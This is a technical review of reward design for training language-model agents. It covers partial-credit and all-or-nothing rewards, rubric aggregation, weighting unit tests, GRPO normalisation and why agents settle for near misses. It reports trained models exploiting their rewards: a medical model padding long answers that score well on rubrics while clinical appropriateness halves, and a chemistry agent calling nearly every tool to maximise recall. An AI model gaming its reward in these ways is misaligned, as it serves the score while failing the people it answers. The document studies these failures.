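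Gates can also be graded, so that failing one reduces the reward without removing it. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) multiplies a weighted average of content scores by a format factor that never falls below 0.05 and a length factor that never falls below 0.1. WebShop's type factor has a similar level of 0.1. Nonzero floors matter when the training method compares outputs within a group. If every output in a group has a bad format, a factor of 0 would erase the reward differences that come from content. A shared factor of 0.05 shrinks those differences, but normalising by the standard deviation restores them.

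A stricter rule doesn't guarantee better training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares many aggregation rules, including an equal average, a minimum and a sum whose weights adapt to meet a target. In a setting that rewards answers for being correct and brief, all of these lost more than half of their performance, while the paper's own method kept about 90%. If both checks are pass or fail, a minimum gives a correct but long answer the same 0 as a wrong one, so it doesn't prioritise correctness over brevity.

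### ScopeIF: credit for narrow misses

*ScopeIF* adds graded credit for broken requirements to a count of the ones fully met. It is designed to keep many small partial credits from adding up to more than one requirement met in full.

The calculation starts with the size of each violation. If a text has a limit of 100 words, the violation is the number of extra words divided by a scale for that limit. The credit is exp(−3*v*), where *v* is the scaled violation. With a scale of 100 words, a text of 110 words gets a credit of 0.74 and a text of 200 words gets 0.05. If the requirement applies to several parts of the text, such as every paragraph, the credit is the geometric mean over the parts. The reward for the whole response is then

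$$R = \frac{m + \bar{g}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of requirements, *m* is the number fully met and *ḡ* is the average credit for the broken ones. Because the credits are averaged before they enter the sum, all the broken requirements together add less than one that is fully met.

Suppose response A meets three of four requirements but is twice the permitted length. Response B meets two and misses each of the other two by 10%.

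| Response | Fully met | Credit for broken requirements | Plain average | *ScopeIF* reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 2 | 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

A plain average of the credits ranks B above A, but the *ScopeIF* reward ranks A higher. Under its formula, a response that fully meets more requirements always scores higher than one that fully meets fewer, and the paper describes each fully met requirement as a discrete jump in the reward.

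However, the jump can be very small. A response that meets three requirements and exceeds the word limit by one word earns a reward of 0.99. *ScopeIF* therefore rewards near misses at least as much as counting does, and often more. It is meant to provide a signal when full success is rare, and it does little to discourage stopping just short of full success.

The researchers tested the design on 1,000 instructions with about five requirements each, training two models with different rewards. The figures are percentages.

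| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B: requirements met | Qwen3-4B: all met | Qwen3-8B: requirements met | Qwen3-8B: all met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 43.8 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 50.5 | 10.5 | 55.1 | 14.2 |
| Share of requirements met | 55.2 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 17.7 |
| Plain average of graded credits | 58.6 | 14.1 | 62.2 | 16.0 |
| *ScopeIF* | 60.9 | 15.3 | 64.9 | 19.6 |

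On the larger model, replacing the simple count with a plain average of graded credits slightly raised the share of requirements met but lowered the share of fully correct responses from 17.7% to 16.0%. The *ScopeIF* formula is meant to fix this problem, and it raised both measures. The benefit was less consistent on other tests. On IFHierBench, a benchmark of requirements that apply to particular parts of a text, the smaller model got 20.7% of prompts fully right with the plain average and 18.8% with *ScopeIF*.

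### ProRubric: criteria that must hold together

A rubric is a checklist of criteria that a language model judge applies to a response. Designers usually combine the judge's verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much this can harm medical advice, where some criteria matter far more than others.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum and tracked two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about 10,900 characters in reply to a prompt that mentioned only that a baby had a fever, and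 it failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it.

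Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into between two and five groups, which follow the stages of a medical consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where *W*ₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one example.

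Suppose a rubric has twelve equally weighted criteria in three groups of four. An answer that misses one criterion earns 0.92 under a plain sum but 0.67 with the groups. An answer that misses three earns 0.75 under the sum. With the groups, it earns 0.67 if all three misses are in the same group, but 0 if each group has one.

Grouping criteria gives a weak model less guidance than a plain sum does. If the model meets each of the other three criteria in a group half the time, independently, then learning to meet the fourth raises the reward only when all three are met, which happens one time in eight. A plain sum would reward meeting the fourth criterion every time. With a single group, ProRubric is an all-or-nothing reward, and in about two thirds of the GRPO groups every response received the same reward.

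| Reward (Qwen3-4B, medical questions) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, no failure clauses | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit inside each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

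ProRubric recovered about 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. Partial credit inside each group did about as well, and so did a single mark for the whole checklist. The experiment therefore doesn't show that criteria have to be all-or-nothing within a group. The paper concludes only that the better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. All of them left the model's appropriateness well below its untrained level. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

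The researchers tested other explanations for the loss. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the criteria's weights left it at 25.3. The remedy was less simple in science. Sorting the original criteria into groups recovered at most 3.2 points there, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

### VeRPO: weighting tests by difficulty

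In programming, the requirements are often unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on the share of tests passed and finds a bias towards easy tests. Most tests for a typical problem are easy, so they make up most of the total. When Qwen3-8B attempted problems from a collection called TACO before training, 53% of the problems had more than 90% easy tests, meaning tests that over 80% of the model's programs passed.

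If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes 18 easy tests but fails the two hard ones earns 0.9. Another program might pass both hard tests but earn only 0.85 because a small mistake makes it fail three easy ones. The second program may be closer to a real solution, but it gets the lower reward.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, changes the weights in two steps. It first estimates each test's pass rate ρ from the model's current attempts and gives the test a weight of exp(−2ρ), so tests the model rarely passes count for more. It then divides this weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate, which stops a large cluster of easy tests from dominating just because of its size.

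If the easy tests in the example have a pass rate of 0.9 and the hard ones 0.1, and the estimate keeps the two clusters separate, the two hard tests have about 83% of the total weight instead of 10%. Passing only the easy tests now earns about 0.17 of the maximum. A near miss that fails one hard test earns about 0.58, compared with 0.95 under the plain pass rate. The weights change as the model improves and pass rates rise.

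VeRPO also has a separate reward for passing every test. It calculates an advantage for each reward and adds the two advantages, so it is a version of the sum with a bonus. Wang and colleagues let the model make up to four attempts at each problem and compared VeRPO with GRPO trained only on full success. VeRPO raised the share of problems solved by an average of 3.13 percentage points across benchmarks, and from 31.61% to 40.44% on Codeforces, a set of competition problems. With a single attempt per problem, the average gain was 1.26 points.

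Several variants of the reward help explain the gain on Codeforces:

| Reward | Problems solved on Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|
| Full success only | 31.61 |
| Plain pass rate only | 33.36 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 37.62 |
| Plain pass rate plus full success | 35.75 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests plus full success | 40.44 |

The weights and the reward for full success each helped. Wang and colleagues write that rewarding the plain pass rate did worse than rewarding only full success, but in their results it did worse on two of the five benchmark measures and slightly better on the other three, including Codeforces.

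### Tool calls: prerequisites and extras

Some requirements only matter if another has been met. The right argument values are useless in a call to the wrong tool, but an additive reward still gives credit for them. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making each part of the reward depend on the part before it. A call earns nothing if the tool name is wrong, 0.4 if it is right, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and a final 0.3 if all the values are right as well.

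On API-Bank, a test of tool use, a model trained with this reward reached 72.2% accuracy. Models trained with the same method for selecting training examples reached 65.3% with an additive reward and 64.8% with a binary one. The exact weights mattered less than the gates, as seven settings of the weights all gave between 69.3% and 72.5%.

The gates work in only one direction, though, so wrong values don't cancel the credit for the right tool and argument names. The mistaken bank transfer described earlier, which sent the wrong sum to the wrong person, would still earn 0.7. A designer could reduce this credit by giving the values more weight.

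Liu and colleagues' reward also has no penalty for unnecessary calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward with the same gap. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as compound databases and calculators. One version of the reward was recall, the share of the required calls that the model made, so extra calls did not lower it.

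The model learned to call almost everything. It made 98% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of its attempts, it used up its budget without giving an answer.

Dariani and colleagues fixed this by replacing recall with F1. This measure combines recall with precision, the share of the model's calls that were required:

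$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a question needs three calls and the model makes 18, including the right three, its recall is 1 but its F1 is 0.29. A model that makes two of the three calls and no others has a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. With three F1 rewards, the average number of calls fell to between 3.06 and 3.16, and every attempt ended with an answer.

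F1 penalises extra calls but still gives near misses a high score. A model that makes three of four required calls and no others earns 0.75 under recall and 0.86 under F1, because its precision is perfect. Like recall, the weighted criteria in the medical experiment gave the model little reason to leave anything out, and the model's answers grew to four times their original length.

### When a sum is the right rule

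A sum describes what the user wants well when some parts of the request are dispensable. Someone shopping for shoes might like free delivery, a particular shade of blue and a price under 90 dollars, but be willing to give up any one of these for the other two. An equally weighted sum would give a pair that lacks only free delivery a score of 0.67, which is closer to the shopper's view than the 0 it would get from an all-or-nothing reward.

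Weights let some requirements count more than others. A designer can check them by asking which trade-offs the user would accept. If the right size has a weight of 0.4 and the other three requirements have 0.2 each, getting the size right earns exactly as much as meeting two of the others. If no combination of the others could make up for the wrong size, size needs more than half of the total weight, so that any shoe in the right size earns more than any shoe in the wrong one. But a shoe in the wrong size can still earn almost half of the reward, whereas a gate would reduce its reward to 0.

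Some tasks in the ProRubric experiments suit a weighted sum. In writing, training with the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The sum also did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions where breadth is a goal. It scored 62.9 against 61.1 on the smaller model and 65.8 against 64.9 on the larger one. A reader who wants a broad survey can accept one useful point in place of another, but more general advice doesn't make up for a missing referral when a parent asks about a baby's fever.

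## Why training can settle on near misses

Training with partial credit can leave an agent settling for near misses, even though a full match earns more. For example, the agent may keep buying a shoe in size 8 for a reward of 0.75, when the same shoe in the requested size 9 would earn 1. This can happen in at least three ways. The delay and risk of looking for a better shoe may outweigh the extra 0.25. Training may raise the probability of near misses so fast that full matches become rarer. GRPO may also magnify a small improvement until it has the same effect as a complete success.

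If further searching loses more reward than it gains, buying the near miss is the best policy under the reward, and more training will only reinforce it. The effects of probability and scaling, by contrast, can keep an agent buying near misses even when full matches would earn it more reward.

### When searching on isn't worth it

Suppose the agent has found a shoe that meets every requirement except size, and the listing has no size 9. It can buy the size 8 now and earn 0.75, or go back to the search page. Say another search has a 0.3 chance of finding a full match. If the search fails, the agent usually returns to the size 8 shoe and buys it, but one time in five it reaches its step limit without buying anything and earns 0. After a failed search, it therefore earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 on average.

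Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, which means multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each delay. With a discount of 0.95 for the extra search, the value of continuing is

$$0.95 \times (0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6) = 0.684$$

This is less than 0.75, so an agent that maximises its reward will buy the size 8 shoe. Searching would give a higher expected reward only if the chance of finding a full match were above 47%.

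Under a sparse success reward, the size 8 shoe is worth nothing, either now or as a fallback. Continuing to search is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so the agent keeps searching, as it would for any chance of success above zero.

Without discounting, step limits or a risk of losing the item, this mechanism disappears. An agent that can always come back to the size 8 shoe at no cost has nothing to lose by looking further. If its chance of finding a full match is *p*, continuing is worth 0.75 + 0.25*p*, which is more than 0.75 however small *p* is. Removing only one of the costs may not be enough, though:

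| Discount | Agent can always return to the shoe | Value of searching on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | No | 0.684 | Buy |
| None | No | 0.72 | Buy |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.784 | Search |
| None | Yes | 0.825 | Search |

GRPO's formula doesn't discount later rewards, so a purchase earns the same whether it took five steps or fifty. But nearly all agents have a limit on steps or text and risk running out, as the chemistry model that called almost every tool did.

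Long requests make stopping more attractive. If a request has ten requirements, a near miss is worth 0.9, and with the same one-in-five risk the fallback is worth 0.72. The agent then needs an 81% chance of a full match before another search is worthwhile. A bonus for full success makes stopping less attractive. If half the reward is reserved for meeting all four requirements, the size 8 shoe is worth 0.375 and continuing is worth about 0.48, so the agent keeps searching.

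Stopping early can be the right choice. A shopper who really valued the size 8 shoe three quarters as much as the shoe they asked for, and disliked waiting, would want the agent to make the same choice.

### How a likely near miss gains probability

Shang and colleagues show that policy gradient can stall at a mediocre output even when searching costs nothing. They study a simplified agent that chooses one output from a fixed list. Each output has a logit, a number that determines its probability: the higher an output's logit relative to the others, the more often the agent chooses it. If the outputs have nothing in common, so that training on one leaves the logits of the others alone, each logit changes at the rate

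$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where π(*y*) is the output's current probability and *A*(*y*) is its advantage. The advantage determines whether the logit rises or falls, and the probability affects how fast. An excellent output that the agent rarely produces may therefore gain more slowly than a mediocre one that it produces often. This isn't a matter of bad luck in sampling, because the equation assumes that training uses the exact gradient, with every possible output included.

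In a simulation, the researchers gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and three bad outputs −1 each. The best and mediocre outputs correspond to a full match and a near miss. In one setting, the agent started out choosing the near miss half the time and the full match 5% of the time, which makes the average reward exactly 0:

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
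|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Near miss | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each bad output | −1 | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |

The full match has the highest advantage, but the near miss's logit rises eight times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the full match's probability falls at first, even though its logit is rising.

The near miss can keep this lead for a long time. Suppose the agent chooses it 99% of the time, the full match 0.1% of the time and a bad output the remaining 0.9%. The average reward is 0.784, so the near miss is still slightly above average, and its logit rises about 70 times as fast as the full match's. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) calls this "self-trapping", because the few remaining bad outputs pull the average below the near miss's reward and so keep its advantage positive. With these rewards, the near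 miss's logit starts to fall only when the full match is more than nine times as likely as all the bad outputs together.

In the simulation, the agent first concentrated on the near miss and then stalled. Shang and colleagues repeated the run with the near miss's reward lowered to −1. The average reward then started at −0.9, and only the full match scored above it, so the full match's probability rose from the beginning. They also tried starting probabilities of 5%, 10% and 15% for the full match. The lower the probability, the longer the near miss delayed training. The pattern was similar when they trained on sampled outputs instead of the exact gradient.

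A near miss generally does not gain probability if its reward is below the agent's starting average. The average never falls in this idealised setting, so the near miss does not start to gain probability later either. For example, an agent that already averages 0.8 would not settle on a size 8 shoe worth 0.75. A near miss that the agent almost never produces also makes little difference, whatever its reward. An agent is most likely to settle on a near miss if it does badly on average, often produces near misses and seldom produces full matches.

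### What the theorem proves

Researchers knew about part of this problem before 2026. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes a "gravity well" that Mei and colleagues had identified in 2020, in which training drifts towards a suboptimal choice and then slows. According to Shang and colleagues, that earlier analysis showed that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to escape. It did not establish when or how far a policy would become concentrated in this way.

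Their Theorem 1 addresses this by comparing two training runs from the same starting policy. One run uses the true reward, which gives the near miss a middling value. The other uses an altered reward that gives the near miss the minimum and is otherwise identical. For each run, they measure the time until the average true reward is within a small margin of the maximum, with the margin chosen so that near misses alone cannot reach it. If *t*⋆ is the time with the true reward and *t*⋆ⁿᵒ⁻ᵐᵉᵈ the time with the altered one, then for any *T*, however large,

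$$t_\star - t_\star^{\text{no-med}} \geq T$$

provided that the full match is rare enough at the start.

The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps and outputs with no features in common. There is one full match and one near miss, and all other outputs have the same reward of 0 or less. The detailed version also restricts the starting probabilities. If the near miss has a reward of 0.8, the other outputs must start with a total probability between about 4% and 8%. Below that range, the average reward could already be higher than the near miss's reward, and above it, the near miss might not be common enough to dominate.

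For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the formula requires the full match to start with a probability below about one in a million. The simulation was far outside the proof's limits, with the full match at 5% to 15% and the bad outputs at 35% to 45%, and it still stalled. The effect therefore occurs much more widely than the proof covers.

The proof first shows that the full match keeps losing probability until the agent produces almost nothing but the near miss. It then shows that the policy moves towards the full match very slowly, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the agent's outputs vary so little that training has little to compare. Under the altered reward, the near miss never has a positive advantage and the policy shifts directly to the full match.

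The gap between the two training times can be arbitrarily large, but the theorem guarantees only slow growth in their ratio. If π⋆ is the full match's starting probability, the time with the true reward grows at least in proportion to π⋆^(−14/13), and the time with the altered reward grows at most in proportion to π⋆^(−1). Making the full match ten times rarer multiplies the first bound by about 12 and the second by 10. Both runs slow down a great deal as full matches become rarer, and the near miss adds to this existing delay.

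A designer couldn't detect this problem by checking how much the rewards vary before training. Low variation usually means slow learning, but here the true reward varies more at the start than the altered reward, with a variance of 0.82 compared with 0.19 in the 5% setting. The variation collapses later, when the agent has settled on the near miss.

For a shopper who has no use for a size 8 shoe, the roles of the two rewards are reversed. The true reward for the shoe is the minimum, and the partial-credit reward is intermediate. A corollary of the theorem covers this case with the same bounds. Rewarding a near miss less than a full match makes full matches the best policy, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches that policy in a reasonable time.

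Another option may be to change the training method instead of the reward. *Delightful Gradients* notes that the standard update can take exponentially long to escape a suboptimal choice, even with exact gradients. It proposes adjusting each part of the update by the product of the output's advantage and its surprisal (how unlikely the output was), which would make a rare success count for more.

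### When a near miss helps the agent reach a full match

In practice, the near miss and the full match may share most of their steps, which the discussion so far has ignored. To buy the right shoe in the wrong size, the agent has to write a good search query, recognise the right product and open its page. If the page also offers size 9, the agent needs only one more click for a full match. Training that reinforces the near miss will reinforce these useful steps too.

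Shang and colleagues represent this with a list of features φ(*y*) for each output. The general equation is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the output's effect on itself, multiplied by the squared length of its feature vector. The sum is the effect of all the other outputs. The inner product ⟨φ(*z*), φ(*y*)⟩ is positive if the two outputs are similar, zero if they are unrelated and negative if their features point in opposing directions. A near miss with a positive advantage raises the logits of similar outputs and lowers those of opposing ones.

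The researchers simulated all three cases, again with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 5% for the full match and 50% for the near miss. The full match's feature vector had a length of 1.5 and the near miss's a length of 1. From these settings, the equation gives the following rates at the start of training:

| Relation between near miss and full match | Inner product | Change in full match's logit | Change in near miss's logit |
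|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Opposing | −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similar | 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The agent stalled for longer in the opposing case than in the unrelated one. In the similar case, it favoured the near miss less strongly and still learned the full match.

According to the theory, if the features oppose each other, training from some starting policies never raises the average reward above the near miss's own reward, however long it continues. The agent could produce the full match almost every time, but policy gradient never reaches the settings required from these starting points.

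If the near miss and the full match have similar enough features, giving the near miss a low reward causes training to fail. Penalising the near miss also pushes the agent away from the full match, so it never learns to prefer the full match. Training then succeeds only if the near miss earns a middling reward. This result holds only for some degrees of similarity and some feature lengths, but it shows that giving near misses no reward is not always right.

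In a large language model, these features come from the network rather than from a designer, and they change during training, whereas the theory treats them as fixed. A designer can still make an informed guess, for example that picking a size is easier to learn once the agent can find the shoe. It is harder to guess whether learning to open with a verb will help a model put its words in alphabetical order.

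### How GRPO magnifies small improvements

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which calculates advantages by comparing the rewards of outputs within a group. The paper explains that this suits reward models because they usually learn from comparisons between outputs. But dividing by the group's standard deviation removes information about how large the differences in reward were.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the shoe request. Six purchases meet two of the four requirements and two meet three. In a second group of eight, six purchases earn nothing and two are full matches:

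| Group | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the better two | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.5, two at 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.108 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| Six at 0, two at 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 0.75 |

The near misses get exactly the same advantage as the full matches. Whenever a group has only two levels of reward, the advantage of the better outputs depends on how many there are and not on how much better they are. If *k* of *G* outputs are at the higher level, each has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*), which is √3 in both groups. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which gives 1.62 for both.)

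Groups of two lose the most information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards. When compared with an output that passes neither check, an output that passes one gets the same advantage as an output that passes both would.

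GDPO normalises each reward separately, so passing both checks counts twice as much as passing one. If each of the four shoe requirements were a separate reward, then in a group of eight with two successes, going from meeting none to meeting all four would give an advantage of about 6.9, while gaining only one requirement would give 1.73. A final rescaling across the whole batch changes these figures but keeps the four-to-one ratio.

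Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps once the agent produces mostly near misses. If seven purchases in a group earn 0.75 and one earns 1, the full match has an advantage of about 2.65 and each near miss has about −0.38. A sparse reward would give the same advantages, even though the rewards here differ by only 0.25. Without the division, the full match's advantage would be about 0.22.

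The two rewards differ more when the group also has worse purchases. Suppose there is one full match, four near misses at 0.75 and three purchases at 0.25. Under partial credit, the full match has an advantage of 1.46 and each near miss has 0.56. The advantages of the four near misses add up to 2.25, more than that of the full match. As before, the effect is probability times advantage, with the number of samples in place of the probability. Under a sparse reward, the near misses would have negative advantages.

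If all eight purchases earn 0.75, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group, just as it would from eight zeros under a sparse reward. Partial credit avoids the sparse-reward problem at the beginning of training, but the problem reappears when only the last requirement is unmet.

Several methods leave out the division. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. They argue that dividing gives too much weight to questions on which the outputs earn nearly the same reward, usually because the question is very easy or very hard. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing gives an improvement on a question the model solves with probability *p* a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when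 it is 1%. With a sparse reward, the extra weight on hard questions might help, because it strengthens the signal from rare full successes.

In the shoe example, Dr. GRPO gives the full matches four times the advantage of the near misses (last column of the table), but it does not necessarily lead to better training. *GDPO* reports that leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not improve performance overall on a tool-calling task. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as one trained with GDPO, but it failed to learn the required format. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Neither experiment was designed to isolate near misses, so it is unclear how much the scaling contributes to the problem in practice.

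### An experiment with pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues also tested whether partial credit can hold back a real language model. They added the same two writing constraints to each of 4,000 prompts, taking the constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using GRPO with one of two rewards. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the binary reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

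One pair of constraints differed greatly in difficulty. The response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The model learned only the easier constraint with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward.

The binary reward succeeded in only about half of the runs, though, and in the others the model learned neither constraint. Even runs with the same random seed could differ, because small variations in the graphics processors' calculations affect which outputs the model produces. If full successes are very rare, a few early ones can determine whether a run succeeds.

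For this pair, partial credit led to a near miss, while the binary reward led to either full success or nothing. A developer who can do several runs might prefer the binary reward, since a failed run is easy to recognise and repeat. With only one run, the choice depends on whether a response that meets just the easy constraint is at all useful.

The second, more balanced pair required exactly 13 numbers, with each word on a new line. The model started with a similar probability of meeting each constraint, and both rewards worked well. Tests with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, had similar results. Training with partial credit could stall on the easier constraint of an uneven pair, but both rewards tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy at the start.

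The result for uneven pairs of constraints fits the theory. Outputs that meet only the easy constraint are common and earn a middling reward, while outputs that meet both are rare. Once the model always meets the easy constraint and hardly ever meets the hard one, nearly all its outputs earn 0.5, so GRPO has almost no reward differences to learn from. But the experiment did not separate the effect of likely near misses from the effect of GRPO's scaling, and either could have contributed.

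Related problems have appeared in other settings. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found that reinforcement learning can pass through a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time even when learning several together would be better. They think this happens partly because an agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues observe that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it, whatever the weights. Raising the harder constraint's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore not be enough.

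The set-up was fairly favourable to the binary reward. The researchers sampled 96 outputs from Qwen3-1.7B for each prompt, with 16 prompts in each training step. If the model meets both constraints once in 1,000 attempts, about 9% of groups of that size will contain a full success, compared with under 1% of groups of eight. A developer with less computing power might see the binary reward fail more than half the time.

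The researchers also tried several pairs for each model and reported those that showed representative behaviour. The experiment establishes that partial credit can stall on the easier constraint, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two constraints, whereas a shopping agent has to deal with different requirements in each request. (How the two rewards compare in other trials is the subject of a later section.)

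Partial credit can still teach both constraints when one is much easier than the other at the start. The paper's appendix has two more such pairs for Qwen3-1.7B. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required the model to open with a verb and to count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. The model quickly learned both constraints in each pair with partial credit, but it failed to learn one of the pairs with the binary reward. Shang and colleagues note that the binary reward often fails this way when the model almost never meets both constraints at the start.

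A difference in starting difficulty is therefore a warning sign but not a reliable predictor. Partial credit may have worked for these pairs because their outputs were similar, so that learning one constraint made the other easier, but the researchers did not measure this. Before training, a developer can sample a few thousand responses and count how often the model meets each constraint and how often it meets both. A binary reward can reinforce the responses that meet both. If there are none, it will probably fail, and partial credit may be worth trying even when one constraint is much easier.

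## What happened to shopping agents trained or scored this way

The first agent trained on WebShop's partial-credit reward scored higher after that training but completed no more requests. Yao and colleagues began with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy human demonstrations, using about 1,000 recorded shopping trips. One language model learned to write search queries, and another learned which button to click. The researchers then froze the query writer and trained the clicking model further by policy gradient on the purchase reward.

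A full match has a reward of 1, so a success rate of 29.1% contributes 29.1 points to the score. The remaining points come from failed purchases. The last column shows those remaining points divided by the share of attempts that failed.

| Shopper | Score | Success rate | Points from failed purchases | Average reward of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (buy the first search result) | 45.6 | 9.6% | 36.0 | 0.40 |
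| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 30.8 | 0.43 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 33.7 | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 22.5 | 0.56 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.5 points. The whole gain came from failed purchases, which contributed 2.9 points more than before, while full matches contributed 0.4 points less.

Many of these failures were probably too poor to count as near misses. Their average reward of 0.47 corresponds to meeting about half the requirements, although the type factor lowers some of the rewards. In one example, a shopper asked for easy-to-install white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The agent searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size or colour. It received a reward of 0.2. A human shopper searched again with a shorter query, selected both options and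 received a reward of 1.

In the other example, the request was for a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in a style called "gingko light". The human took 17 actions, looking at several products and going back to the first one. The agent again searched once, opened one product and bought it, for a reward of 0.25. A reward that low could come from meeting a single requirement, such as the price limit.

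### Shorter episodes and fewer options

The agent's behaviour changed more than its success rate did. After reinforcement learning, its average episode length fell from 9.4 pages to 4.8 (4.5 elsewhere in the paper), and its longest episode was five pages. Human experts averaged 11.3 pages. The agent's scores for attributes, product type and price all rose, but its option score, the share of requested options it selected, fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for experts.

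Yao and colleagues then tried the agents on the real Amazon and eBay websites, without further training. They used 100 of the test requests and scored the purchases by hand. The table gives each figure before and after reinforcement learning.

| Site | Score | Success rate | Points from failed purchases | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 59.9 → 62.4 | 29.1% → 28.7% | 30.8 → 33.7 | 45.2 → 38.9 |
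| Amazon | 61.5 → 65.9 | 27% → 25% | 34.5 → 40.9 | 53.7 → 47.0 |
| eBay | 58.2 → 62.3 | 21% → 21% | 37.2 → 41.3 | 52.3 → 39.5 |

The pattern was the same on all three sites. On Amazon and eBay, the attribute score rose by about 10 points while the option score fell. People scored these purchases, so WebShop's strict text matching is unlikely to explain the fall. But the researchers tested agents they had already trained, so the results don't show whether another training run would end the same way.

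### Was partial credit the cause?

The evidence that success fell is very weak. The drops on WebShop and Amazon each amount to only two purchases, and the success rate varied by about 2.4 points between repeated runs of imitation learning alone. The score varied by about 1.9 points between those runs, so even its 2.5-point gain is modest. The shorter episodes and the lower option score are clearer changes.

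The experiment also had no agent trained on a sparse success reward. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether partial credit or something else in the training made the agent stop exploring. The comparison would have been practical, since the imitation agent already completed 29% of requests and would have earned the sparse reward often.

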